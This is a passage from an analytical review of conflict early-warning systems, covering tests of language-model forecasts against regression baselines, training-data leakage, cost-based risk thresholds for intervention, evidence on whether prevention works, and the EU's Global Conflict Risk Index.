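| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |

The evidence that retrieval helped is weak, even for Israel and Iran, where it looks strongest. With retrieval, the reported error fell by more than half for Israel and by nearly half for Iran, but it did not improve in the three African countries. Several of these figures are doubtful. Ethiopia's results are identical in both runs on every measure, although the paper's text describes an improvement there. Israel's results with retrieval match those of a different and weaker model, LLaMA-2, without retrieval, to four decimal places on every measure, so one set is probably a copying error. The fractions for Iran imply 60 cases in one run and 65 in the other.

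With retrieval, GPT-4 chose the correct label less often in four countries and just as often in Ethiopia, but it got better at recognising the less common labels in Sudan, Israel and Iran.

Nemkova and colleagues also converted the death forecasts into labels, and present the 83% accuracy for Somalia without retrieval as a sign of useful knowledge. However, the precision and recall they report are only possible if the model predicted the same label for every month, so always forecasting that label would be equally accurate. The study does not compare the death forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as the average of the weekly counts that GPT-4 was given.

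### A comparison with logistic regression

A follow-up paper, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), did include benchmarks. It covered 22 countries and tested predictions of whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. That happened in 132 of the 660 test cases, a base rate of 20%. The hit rates and precision below combine the study's results for three groups of countries. F1 is a single score that is high only when hit rate and precision are both high.

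| Forecast | Hit rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "escalation" | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 59% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3 | 83% | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3 with event counts | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 18% | 16% | 0.17 |

The regression did best, using only recent patterns of violence and not the country's name. GPT-4o, when given event counts, did worse than choosing cases at random.

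Llama-3.3 forecast escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o forecast no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that language models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them.

The results don't justify such a broad conclusion. In the basic test, the language models were given only a country's name and a date. That left almost nothing to distinguish one month from another, so it isn't surprising that they gave the same answer every month. The event counts added later didn't include deaths and stopped before the 30 days of data that the regression used. The regression was also trained on 968 earlier cases. The study does show that an official shouldn't ask a chatbot for a conflict forecast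 without giving it recent data, and that three monthly counts are not enough.

### Remembered outcomes

GPT-4 had another advantage in the 2025 test that a real forecaster would lack, because its training text included reports on part of the period it was asked to forecast. A language model asked in 2026 for the risk of war in Ethiopia as of October 2020 has been trained on accounts of the Tigray war, so a good answer may reflect those accounts rather than an ability to forecast. This data leakage is hard to remove because retraining a large language model on only earlier data for each month of a test, as Mueller and Rauh did with their random forest, would be prohibitively expensive.

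Telling a language model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models were told to pretend not to know an outcome. Web search can also reveal the outcome, because a search for old news can return pages written or updated after the event. For these reasons, the review treats several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters as doubtful. One of those claims was based on 177 past questions and did not hold up on a different set.

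To avoid testing a language model on outcomes it may have seen in training, evaluators should use only questions whose answers came after its training ended, preferably ones still open when it makes its forecast. This works well for monthly death counts but badly for rare onsets. The Early Warning Project recorded seven new mass killings in nine years, so a test on the 12 months after a model's training ended would include less than one on average. The model would be long obsolete by the time enough onsets had occurred to evaluate it.

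### AI systems of 2026 against skilled people

AI systems have become much better forecasters since GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. On general questions about politics, economics and world events, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

The fairest evidence comes from Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reports that an AI had, for the first time, won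 the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, has questions closer to what the conflict models forecast. Half of the score comes from questions that software generates from databases, including ACLED, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

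The data on human forecasters in that comparison are limited. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. According to *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on just 57 market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they worked alone and in a hurry, and that some language models shown a market's price copied it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In April 2026 it also pointed to their large lead on market questions, but Cassi's system had eliminated that lead by July.

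None of these results includes a separate score for conflict. ForecastBench's database questions mix ACLED counts with share prices and the weather, so a system could match the superforecasters overall while being better or worse than them at forecasting violence. Many of the conflict questions also concern wars already under way, where recent death counts are a strong guide. No published test seems to have compared the 2026 systems with VIEWS or ConflictForecast on the same live questions, so it is unknown whether they would beat a benchmark like Conflictology or manage the harder task of predicting a first outbreak in a peaceful country. They could plausibly do well at that harder task, since they can read local news in many languages and ConflictForecast's skill on hard cases came from news.

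A government considering intervention also needs conditional forecasts, such as the risk of war with and without mediation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts these first among the open questions about AI forecasting. They are hard to score because only one of the two conditions occurs.

### Where warning systems agree

Most officials already have several forecasts to choose from, and Rød and colleagues found that many of the same countries appear at the top of the different risk lists.

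Agreement among the systems on the highest-risk countries is reassuring, but their forecasts aren't independent. The systems use many of the same sources, and nearly all give high risks to countries with recent violence. An error in the death counts may therefore make a country look dangerous in several systems at once.

Lists that forecast different events can rank countries very differently without contradicting each other. The Early Warning Project's 2025–26 list puts Burma, Chad, Sudan and India at the top for new mass killings, but of these only Sudan is among the ten countries where VIEWS forecasts the most deaths in 2026. India can have a fairly high risk of a new campaign of killing without being likely to have one of the world's deadliest wars. The war in Ukraine can be very deadly even if the risk of a new mass killing within the country isn't high.

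When two systems disagree, a user should therefore check first whether they forecast the same event over the same period, and then how recent their data are. If neither explains the difference, the country deserves a closer look, because at least one model captures something that the other omits or misrepresents. Finding out which model that is requires access to the data and code. Rød and colleagues found that many systems need to improve this access, and they propose common standards and shared platforms.

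### Combining people and models

*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (2022), a review of eleven systems by the Dutch institute HCSS, recommends mixing qualitative and quantitative methods. The Early Warning Project did this in sequence. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the project's expert survey helped to pick 17 higher-risk countries for the crowd to follow. The project didn't combine the crowd's probabilities with the model's, so its work doesn't show whether combining them would have been more accurate.

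*When Do Language Models Add Value* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested language models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models, working without web access, had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the language models' forecasts to the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

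A less accurate forecaster can help if its errors are different. Call the existing forecast *g*, the language model's forecast *f* and the outcome *y* (1 or 0). The simplest combination moves part of the way from one to the other:

combined forecast = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

With *g* at 10%, *f* at 30% and λ at 0.2, the result is 14%. The value of λ that gives the best Brier score is

λ = −mean of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) / mean of (*f* − *g*)²

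The numerator is positive if the language model's forecast tends to be higher than the existing forecast when the existing one is too low, and lower when it is too high. If the differences don't follow this pattern, λ is zero and the language model adds nothing, however confident its forecasts are. Tiwari and colleagues estimated these weights from earlier questions, separately for each source of forecasts where there was enough data.

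The language models helped more where a market or crowd had few participants, and the 29 people forecasting for Mali would count as a small crowd. The models helped only about half as much when their input included the existing forecast, so an organisation that wants a second opinion would do better to get the model's forecast before sharing its own.

The gain is small in absolute terms, lowering the Brier score from about 0.076 to 0.073. It may not carry over to conflict, because ACLED was one of five databases that together supplied only 520 of the questions. People seem to gain more from working with AI directly. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, though these were also general questions.

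## How high a risk justifies intervention

Mueller and Rauh used a simple cost model to derive a risk threshold for intervention. The model combines ConflictForecast's probabilities with the costs of conflict and intervention.

### A threshold from costs

Let *q* be the forecast risk of a conflict, *I* the cost of intervening, *D* the damage the conflict would do, and *p* the chance that an intervention stops a conflict that was coming. There are four possible outcomes, with these expected costs:

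| | A conflict was coming | No conflict was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | *I* + (1 − *p*) × *D* | *I* |
| Don't intervene | *D* | 0 |

An official who waits can expect a loss of *q* × *D*. One who intervenes pays *I* for certain and still risks a loss of *D* if the intervention fails, for an expected cost of *I* + *q* × (1 − *p*) × *D*. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

*q* > *I* / (*p* × *D*)

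Mueller and Rauh illustrate their model with an intervention that costs $1 billion a month and a conflict that does $100 billion of damage. If one intervention in four works, intervention is justified when the risk of conflict exceeds 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. If only one in 20 works, the threshold is 20%.

They found their own thresholds by simulation, applying ConflictForecast's monthly forecasts to the years 2005 to 2020 and looking for the cutoff with the lowest total cost. This was 4.7% for the effective intervention and about 20% for the ineffective one, close to the formula's results. The small gap probably reflects imperfect calibration and chance, since the formula assumes that the forecast probabilities are exactly right.

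The rule is a version of the one King and Zeng applied to the State Failure Task Force, in which a miss is *C* times as bad as a false alarm. Here *C* is (*p* × *D* − *I*) / *I*, which is 24 for the effective intervention and 4 for the ineffective one. The task force's cutoff implied a ratio of 60. The cost model has the advantage of splitting this ratio into quantities that people can estimate and argue about separately.

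The thresholds apply to monthly risks. A country that stays at 4.7% a month has a 44% chance of an onset within a year. The Early Warning Project's 7.5% risk for India covers two years, which is about 0.3% a month, so an official can't compare the 7.5% directly with the 4.7% threshold.

When interventions are effective, the simulated policymaker intervenes in about 25 countries a month. Of these interventions, 16% come just before an onset and the rest are false alarms, but the policy still saves $13 trillion over the whole period. When interventions are ineffective, the policymaker intervenes in about ten countries a month and saves $1 trillion.

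Twenty-five interventions a month at $1 billion each would cost $300 billion a year. *How Much Is Prevention Worth?* (Mueller 2017) puts total spending on peacekeeping and humanitarian aid at around $30 billion a year, a tenth of that. Humanitarian funding has since fallen to $15 billion in 2025, the lowest in a decade, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Conflict and Violence Prevention Works. How Do We Sell It Politically*. An agency with a fixed budget should rank countries by expected benefit per dollar, *q* × *p* × *D* / *I*, and work down the list until the money runs out, so its threshold will be higher than the formula's.

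### Whether an onset costs $100 billion

Under Mueller and Rauh's definition, a single death can count as an onset. If each of the 2,112 onsets they count from 1989 to 2020 had caused $100 billion of damage, the total would be $211 trillion, or more than $6 trillion a year.

Mueller and Rauh cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's war cost the country $226 billion in lost output from 2011 to 2016. They rightly call this a small share of the war's total cost, which also includes deaths and displacement. But at $100 billion, a single fatal attack would count as nearly half as costly as six years of lost output in Syria, and a war that paused for a month and resumed would count as another $100 billion.

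Mueller found that armed conflicts with more than 25 battle deaths a year, but below the level of civil war, had no discernible effect on economic growth. But growth was 8.5 percentage points lower than in peacetime in the first year of a civil war, and 4.6 points lower in later years.

The main economic danger in a small conflict is that it may become a large one. In Mueller's data, an armed conflict has a 4.2% chance of turning into a civil war in the next year and a 75% chance of continuing as it is. That means about one in six eventually escalates. If each resulting civil war cost $226 billion, the expected damage from an armed conflict would be about $39 billion. The average for onsets of any size must be lower, since many never reach 25 deaths. The thresholds for an intervention that costs $1 billion change as follows:

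| Damage per onset | Threshold if *p* = 25% | Threshold if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $39 billion | 10% | 51% |
| $10 billion | 40% | None (the formula gives 200%) |

At a cost of $10 billion, even the effective intervention is worthwhile only if the monthly risk is at least 40%, which is about the risk in a country where fighting stopped last month. The ineffective intervention would lose money even if a conflict were certain. On these numbers, intervention is not worthwhile in a country that has been peaceful for ten years, where the average risk is about 0.2% a month.

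However, the assumed cost of intervening also looks too high. Mueller cites a 2007 study by Malcolm Chalmers that priced prevention packages at a minimum of around $1 billion a year, not a month. If intervening costs a twelfth of $1 billion a month and the damage is $10 billion, the threshold for an effective intervention is 3.3%, slightly below the original 4%. The two exaggerations could roughly cancel out, but only by luck, which gives little reason to trust 4.7% as a trigger.

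A single damage figure also hides large differences between countries. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated hypothetical civil wars in four countries. The most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths in China and India and 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria, though the range around each estimate was very wide. The threshold depends on the average toll, which a few enormous wars can pull far above the most likely one.

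The threshold also depends on whose losses count. In *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, Ruggieri and Mueller (2022) estimated for the British foreign ministry that stronger prevention would save $26 billion a month in expected costs, of which $630 million, or about 2.4%, would go to the United Kingdom. If a government received that share of the benefits and counted only its own, its risk threshold for acting would be about 40 times as high. A 4% threshold would then rise above 100%, so the government would never act.

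### Risk stages and the conflict trap

The simple model covers one decision at a time. It leaves out the conflict trap and an official's option to wait and act next month. The Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model includes both. Its best-known application is in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024).

The model starts from ConflictForecast's predictions and sorts every country in every month into one of 12 risk stages. It does this with a hidden Markov model, which treats the forecasts as signs of an underlying condition that nobody observes directly. The researchers chose the number of stages partly by judgement. They then group them as follows:

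- Stages 1 to 4 are very low risk.
- Stages 5 and 6 are high risk with little or no recent violence.
- Stages 7 to 10 are high risk with recent violence.
- Stages 11 and 12 are high violence, averaging 6 and 71 deaths per million people.

The researchers use each country's history since 2000 to calculate how often one stage follows another. A very low-risk country has a 97% chance of still being very low risk three months later and a 2% chance of becoming high risk without violence. A country in stage 4 has a 9% chance of moving to stages 5 to 10 within three months but only a 0.2% chance of moving directly to high violence. Countries leaving high violence also pass through the high-risk stages, often for years, and may return to high violence.

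Each stage has a cost in lost growth, deaths, refugees and aid. A year in stage 12, for instance, goes with a 9.2% fall in output. An intervention makes moves to worse stages less likely and moves to better ones more likely. The model then works out the cheapest policy for every stage, assuming that later decisions will also be the best available. In simplified form, it is worth intervening in a given stage if

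cost of intervening now < expected future cost without the intervention − expected future cost with it

This rule replaces *q* × *p* × *D* in the earlier rule with the reduction in all expected future costs. A peaceful country in stage 9 may lose little this year, but preventing its next war also prevents some of the relapses that would follow.

Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), in *If You Only Have a Hammer*, used the same kind of model to study how early and late action affect each other. They found that being able to de-escalate wars reduces the incentive to prevent them, presumably because a war does less damage if outsiders can end it. Prevention, by contrast, increases the incentive to de-escalate, probably because a restored peace is more valuable if someone will then protect it.

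### Returns of $26 to $103 per dollar

The IMF paper reports that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. In countries with high violence the return is $27. These figures rest mainly on the following assumptions:

- Interventions are 5% effective. The main text of the paper describes a policy with 10% effectiveness, but an appendix explains that the headline returns come from a "neutral" scenario that uses 5%.
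- An intervention costs $3 per person per year, plus $40,000 for each death expected in that stage.
- Governments can use monthly forecasts to choose where to act and can begin within a quarter.
- Each death counts as a loss of $900,000 and each refugee as a cost of $100.
- Benefits continue indefinitely, discounted at 4%.

The low cost of acting early matters a great deal. For a country with Pakistan's population, acting in stage 4 costs $164 million a quarter. Acting in stage 12, when the response might include a ceasefire and a huge peacekeeping force, costs $9.45 billion under the paper's highest price per death. The early cost of $3 per person came from discussions with policymakers because there is little data on what past prevention programmes cost.

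Mueller and colleagues also tested a pessimistic scenario with 2% effectiveness and $200,000 per expected death. Interventions were still worth their cost in every stage if the benefits included economic growth, but only in stages 6, 8, 9 and 10 if they did not. The case for intervening in the other stages therefore depends on the estimated effect on growth, which comes from comparing the same countries in different stages. They accept that reverse causality is a concern, because a collapsing economy can also cause a war.

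The scenarios all assume that intervention costs $3 per person. This figure can be checked against the paper's cost estimate for an actual policy, using grants to improve a government's budget balance by 1.5% of GDP. That would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. If the benefits stayed the same, a return of $75 per dollar spent would fall to about $22 in Chad and $2 in Libya. These figures probably understate the value of grants, which also have other benefits, such as paying for schools.

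Even at $100 per person, the return is above $1 per dollar spent. If benefits rise in proportion to effectiveness, an intervention only 0.2% effective would break even in the scenario with the lowest headline return, $26. The case for prevention therefore holds up fairly well if an intervention is weak, but not if it has no effect or makes things worse, and the scenarios don't include either possibility.

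The returns also provide no risk threshold for intervening, because in the neutral scenario they are positive in every country, including those at very low risk. An official could still use the results to rank countries.

*Conflict Prevention is 100 Times Less Costly than Crisis Response* (Kraus and Iveson, 2025), an article published by the campaign group ONE, later repeats the $103 figure, stating that a dollar can avert "spending of up to $103". But most of the modelled benefit consists of avoided losses of output and life, not money that anyone would have spent on a response. Mueller's 2017 simulation reported donor savings separately. In its neutral scenario, prevention cost donors an average of $2.1 billion a year and saved them about $1.2 billion in aid and peacekeeping. The other $34 billion of benefits went to the countries at risk. Prevention may therefore be an excellent use of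 money even if donors don't recover what they spend.

### Whether prevention works

Mueller wrote in 2017 that there was "no way to causally infer" how much prevention reduces the likelihood of conflict. He assumed reductions of 25%, 50% and 75%, which he considered cautious because Chalmers had used 50% to 80% for conflicts that were about to break out. His neutral scenario of 50% gave a return of roughly $16 per dollar. In 2024, the IMF paper assumed 5% and got returns of up to $103. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one applies to a year and the other to a quarter, and the newer model also counts benefits beyond 15 years. Still, estimated returns can evidently rise severalfold without new findings that prevention works better.

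Other simulations have the same weakness. The Igarapé Institute's *Forecasting dividends of conflict prevention 2020 2030* (2020) estimates savings of $6.6 trillion by 2030 if prevention becomes 50% more effective and $9.8 trillion if it becomes 75% more effective. The savings rise almost exactly in proportion to the assumed improvement.

The IMF paper does offer some evidence of its own. It compares countries where something changed with countries that had a similar forecast of violence but no such change:

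| Change | What followed, relative to similar countries |
|---|---|
| Budget balance at least 1.5% of GDP better than expected | 9% fewer conflict deaths |
| Public spending at least 1.1% of GDP lower than expected | 8.5% more conflict deaths |
| Approval of an IMF programme or review | 1.5 points less chance of any conflict death in a month, and about 4 points less after a year |

Matching on the forecast is a sensible method because it compares countries with similar forecast risk, but it can't rule out every other explanation. A budget may turn out better than expected because a rebellion is fading. IMF programmes also often attract money from other donors, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The estimates are average effects on violence, mostly in countries that already have some, so they provide little evidence about preventing a first outbreak.

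The largest effect the paper cites comes from a separate study, in which Mueller and Rauh found that power-sharing agreements reduce violence by close to 50%. But the parties to such an agreement have already decided to make one. An outside government can offer to mediate, and the offer may have only a small chance of leading to an agreement. The *p* in the formula has to account for both that chance and the agreement's effect on violence.

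Estimates for peacekeeping are higher, such as the 70% of major wars averted that Nygård and colleagues cite. Even if that is roughly right, it applies to places with a war to end or a peace to keep, where forecasting is easiest. Mueller puts the risk of another civil war at almost 18% in the first year after one ends. At that risk, a mission that costs $1 billion and has a 70% chance of preventing a relapse is worthwhile if the war would do more than $8 billion of damage. If the mission is half as effective, the damage would have to exceed $16 billion. Most civil wars probably do more damage than that, so peacekeeping after a war can be justified without a sophisticated forecast.

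Mueller and Rauh found no quantitative measurement of prevention efforts in countries without a recent war. There is better evidence on small programmes. The IMF paper cites a study in which guaranteed public work lowered violence in India, and another in which economic incentives affected whether former fighters in Liberia were willing to fight. Martin, Abbasi and Luna McAdams, who study the cost-effectiveness of peacebuilding at a University of California research centre, point out that researchers have only weak evidence that such programmes affect whether large-scale violence breaks out. Nobody knows, for example, how many former fighters need counselling to stop a war from resuming. The three researchers add that data on what the programmes cost is "nearly non-existent", so *I* is uncertain too.

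### High risk and likely benefit

The expected benefit of intervening is *q* × *p* × *D*, where *q* is the risk of war, *p* is the chance that intervening would prevent it, and *D* is the damage it would do. The riskiest country therefore isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. Suppose one country has a 20% risk of war, but its government refuses to meet mediators, so *p* is 2%. Another has a 5% risk, and its government has asked for help, so *p* is 25%. If the wars would be equally damaging, the expected benefit of intervening is about three times as large in the second country.

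Intervention may well become less effective as risk rises. The IMF paper cites a finding that aid projects in fragile states are about eight percentage points less likely to succeed than similar projects in other developing countries. The paper's own model estimates returns nearly four times as high in high-risk countries with recent violence as in those with high violence, though mostly because early action is much cheaper.

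Forecasting systems estimate only *q*. A ministry that treats a risk ranking as a list of priorities assumes that *p*, *D* and *I* are the same everywhere. A more useful list would add, for each country, what outsiders could do there and whether anyone would let them. Both can change quickly. The NYU Center on International Cooperation warns that rivalry between the great powers is making mediation harder, and that some parties may use talks to buy time before attacking again. If so, estimates of *p* from earlier decades are now too high.

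### When a successful intervention makes a warning look false

If a model correctly warns of war and mediators respond and prevent it, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Critics of conflict forecasting could fairly object that this makes a useful model look inaccurate and lets its defenders excuse any false alarm by crediting prevention.

Successful prevention makes correct warnings look like false alarms, but the effect is modest at plausible levels of effectiveness. Suppose a model issues 100 warnings, 16 of which would be followed by conflict if no one intervened. If officials act on all of them and a quarter of the interventions work, they avert four conflicts, and measured precision falls from 16% to 12%. Of the 88 warnings that then appear false, 84 would have been false without any intervention.

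Mueller and colleagues use forecast errors to test whether a policy works. If it does, forecasts made just before it began should prove too pessimistic, while forecasts for similar countries without the policy should not. In the study of power-sharing, the 12-month forecasts made just before an agreement were much too high. An agency can use the same test if it saves each forecast before anyone acts on it and records what it did next. Mueller recommended in 2017 that donors start by listing their actions in high-risk countries, including those not intended to prevent conflict.

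To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 12%, the test would need almost 1,200 warnings that led to action and as many that didn't. With 25 warnings a month, split evenly, that would take nearly eight years. In practice it would take longer, because successive warnings about the same country aren't independent. For outbreaks in peaceful countries, it could take decades.

Interventions can also distort later forecasts. A model retrained on a period of successful prevention will give the old warning signs less weight, and its forecasts will be too low if the interventions stop. Mueller and Rauh note that publishing a forecast could change what local and foreign actors believe, and so make the forecast either true or false. For instance, investors who read that a country is close to war might withdraw and leave it poorer and more unstable.

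Successful prevention is hard to defend politically for much the same reason, since the money spent on it appears in the budget but a war that didn't happen gets no news coverage. A record of forecast errors like the one Mueller and colleagues used would at least give officials some evidence to present.

### Harm from intervening

In Mueller and Rauh's model, an unnecessary intervention does no harm beyond wasting $1 billion. That is reasonable for a failed round of talks, but sanctions can impoverish people and troops can kill them. Most of this harm falls on the target country and is left out of *I*, which covers only what the intervening government spends.

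Some harm occurs every time. If sanctions reliably cost the target country $10 billion, that amount belongs in *I*, and the threshold in the original example rises from 4% to 44%. Other harm takes the form of a conflict that would not have happened otherwise. Let *h* be the chance that an intervention provokes a conflict in a country that would have stayed at peace. The threshold becomes

*q* > (*I* + *h* × *D*) / ((*p* + *h*) × *D*)

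In the original example, a 1% chance of provoking a conflict raises the threshold from 4% to 7.7%, and a 5% chance raises it to 20%. These small risks have a large effect because most interventions take place in countries where no conflict was coming. In Mueller's simulation, only 11% of high-risk countries would see violence within a year, so about nine in ten interventions could do no good that year but could still do harm.

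Economic intervention, like military intervention, may make violence worse. Lenders often ask governments in trouble to reduce their deficits, and the IMF paper estimates that unexpected spending cuts raise conflict deaths by 8.5%.

The cost model can include any of these harms, and refusing to act can also lead to deaths. But including harm requires an estimate of *h*, and the evidence for it is even thinner than for *p*. Consent and legality are also hard to quantify. A government that invites mediators has accepted the risk for its own country, which isn't true of one that is about to be bombed.

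### Mediation and military force

The same forecast can justify one kind of action and not another. The table below applies the formula that includes harm to a civil war that would do $100 billion of damage. The costs of mediation and aid come from Mueller, who estimated that the UN's political affairs department had about $5 million a year for each country it engaged with, and who used $500 million a year for a typical prevention package. The other numbers are illustrative.

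| Action | Cost per year | Chance of preventing the war | Chance of provoking one | Threshold (yearly risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mediation effort | $5 million | 5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aid package | $500 million | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| Military force | $10 billion | 50% | 10% | 33% |

The threshold for force is more than 300 times the threshold for mediation, even though force is ten times as likely to prevent the war. In Mueller's data, the yearly risk of civil war is 0.09% for a country in stable peace and 5.5% for one that his forecasting model flags as high risk. On these assumptions, mediation is worth trying almost anywhere with a somewhat raised risk, and the aid package is justified in the flagged countries. Force is not justified in any of these countries, or even in one that has just come out of a civil war, where the risk of another is 18%.

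A 2% threshold would therefore be far too low for force and needlessly high for mediation. An agency that can take several kinds of action needs a separate threshold for each, and the cheap, harmless actions should start first. These can also provide information. For example, a mediator who visits the capital may learn whether the danger is real.

However large the estimated damage *D*, the threshold for using force can't fall below *h* / (*p* + *h*), which is 17% in this example, because force could cause the same disaster it aims to prevent. Forecasts for countries at peace rarely reach that level. In the Early Warning Project's 2018–19 edition, only eight countries had a two-year risk of mass killing above 10%. A government considering force would need much more specific evidence, such as intelligence that an army is preparing to attack a particular town.

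## The European Union's system: forecasts that inform officials

In the EU Conflict Early Warning System, a statistical model ranks countries by risk. Officials then consider where outsiders could do any good, because the ranking alone doesn't show this. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has run the system with the European Commission since 2014. The EU aims to find long-standing risks early enough for slow remedies, such as education and jobs programmes, to work. HCSS notes that the EU explicitly does not aim to predict conflicts.

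The EU doesn't publish which countries it selects. But the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023) sets out the procedure, so one can follow a hypothetical warning from 2025:

1. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) runs the Global Conflict Risk Index, which estimates the risk of internal conflict over the next four years. To qualify, a country should be in one of the top three risk categories, the lowest of which is "moderate-low".
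2. Staff add what the index lacks, including intelligence assessments and "horizon scanning" notes, which look about six months ahead for political and security trouble.
3. The EEAS and the Commission propose up to 20 countries or regions. They consider the EU's strategic interests, its leverage and presence, and whether there is an opportunity to prevent violence. They leave out places analysed in the past three years.
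4. Directors from both institutions cut the list to ten at most, senior managers approve it, and the EEAS informs the member states. Departments can request up to five more countries during the year.
5. Over the following year, staff at the EU's delegation (its embassy) analyse the country together with headquarters, member states' embassies and sometimes outside experts. If the risk is latent, they assess ten fields, such as legitimacy, security and the economy. If it is acute, they concentrate on the actors, the causes and possible scenarios.
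6. The delegation writes an action plan with recommendations and deadlines.
7. Officials monitor the country for two years after its selection. The delegation reports on the results two years after the action plan.

An index run in 2025 would cover 2025 to 2028. The action plan might not be ready until late 2026, almost halfway through that period, and the final report would then be due in late 2028. This may be fast enough for a schools programme, but it is far too slow to deal with a coup.

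The questions about leverage and opportunity in step 3 are a rough way to judge how likely an intervention is to succeed. But the EU's own interests also count, so a country in serious danger can lose its place to one that matters more to Europe.

### The Global Conflict Risk Index

The index has 22 variables on politics, security, society, the economy, the environment and demography. They include repression, corruption, income inequality, child mortality and drought. A logistic regression uses them to estimate the probability of a conflict, in any of UCDP's three categories of violence, that kills at least 25 people in a year. Another model estimates the number of deaths, which the JRC converts to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 10. The Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* explains how the two combine:

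risk score = probability of conflict × estimated intensity

A country with a 90% chance of a conflict of intensity 3 scores 2.7, and so does one with a 30% chance of a conflict of intensity 9. Because the intensity scale is logarithmic, the second country's expected death toll is far higher. An official therefore needs to see the probability and intensity as well as the score.

Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022*, trained the model on data for 1991 to 2016 and tested it on data for 2017 to 2020. Its AUC was 0.959, compared with 0.950 for the previous version, and its Brier score was 0.056, compared with 0.073.

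These scores are good, but as in the ICEWS tests, they mostly reflect violence that was already under way. Measures of past and current conflict were by far the strongest predictors.

Some of the improvement may also be hindsight. The new version projects 12 of its variables, such as income per person, into the future. For each country and variable, the researchers picked whichever of two projection methods came closer to the real values for 2017 to 2020. They then measured the benefit of the projections on those same years.

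About half of the variables add almost nothing to accuracy. A model with 11 of them had an AUC of 0.948, against 0.949 for one with all 21. Schvitz and colleagues kept the other ten because they did no harm, and because policymakers are less likely to trust a model that looks too simple. This is reasonable for a tool meant to start discussion among officials, but a variable's presence in the index is not evidence that it helps to forecast conflict.

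None of the 2022 scores depends on a warning threshold, so they don't show how many warnings would be false. Hit rates and false-alarm rates can be worked out for a supplementary random-forest version, which Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Conflict Risk Index*, tested by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data:

| Conflict | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
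|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over national power | 14% | 67% | 1.0% | 92% |
| Subnational | 22% | 66% | 1.1% | 95% |

In the report's tables, peace is the event to detect, so the "specificity" figures are the hit rates for conflict.

The report concludes that the model's precision and accuracy are above 98%. Both figures come from applying the model to the whole dataset, including the cases it was trained on. "Precision" here means the share of peace forecasts that were right. On data held back from training, the model missed a third of the conflicts.

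Even the figures in the table are probably too favourable. *The Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI) Regression model* (Halkia, Ferri and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the index in which the outcome for each year is the worst level of conflict in the following four years. Two consecutive years from one country therefore share three of their four outcome years. If the 2019 model used the same coding and its test split a country's years between the training and test data, the test data could include near-copies of years used in training.

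The 2019 report treats missed conflicts as worse than false alarms. This makes sense because officials review every country before the EU acts, so a false alarm at this stage only takes some staff time. Lowering the threshold raised the hit rate for conflicts over national power from 64% to 92%. But the researchers measured this only on the whole dataset, so the figures don't show how many more false alarms the lower threshold would produce in real use.

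### A faster model for regions within countries

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) updates the index only once a year, and the index doesn't show which parts of a country are at risk. The Dynamic Conflict Risk Model is meant to fill both gaps. According to the JRC's *The Global Conflict Risk Index*, the model forecasts one to six months ahead for regions within African countries, using data on riots, protests, droughts and other extreme weather. The JRC hopes to extend it to the whole world with monthly updates. The developers chose administrative regions over the map squares that VIEWS uses because diplomats find regions easier to work with.

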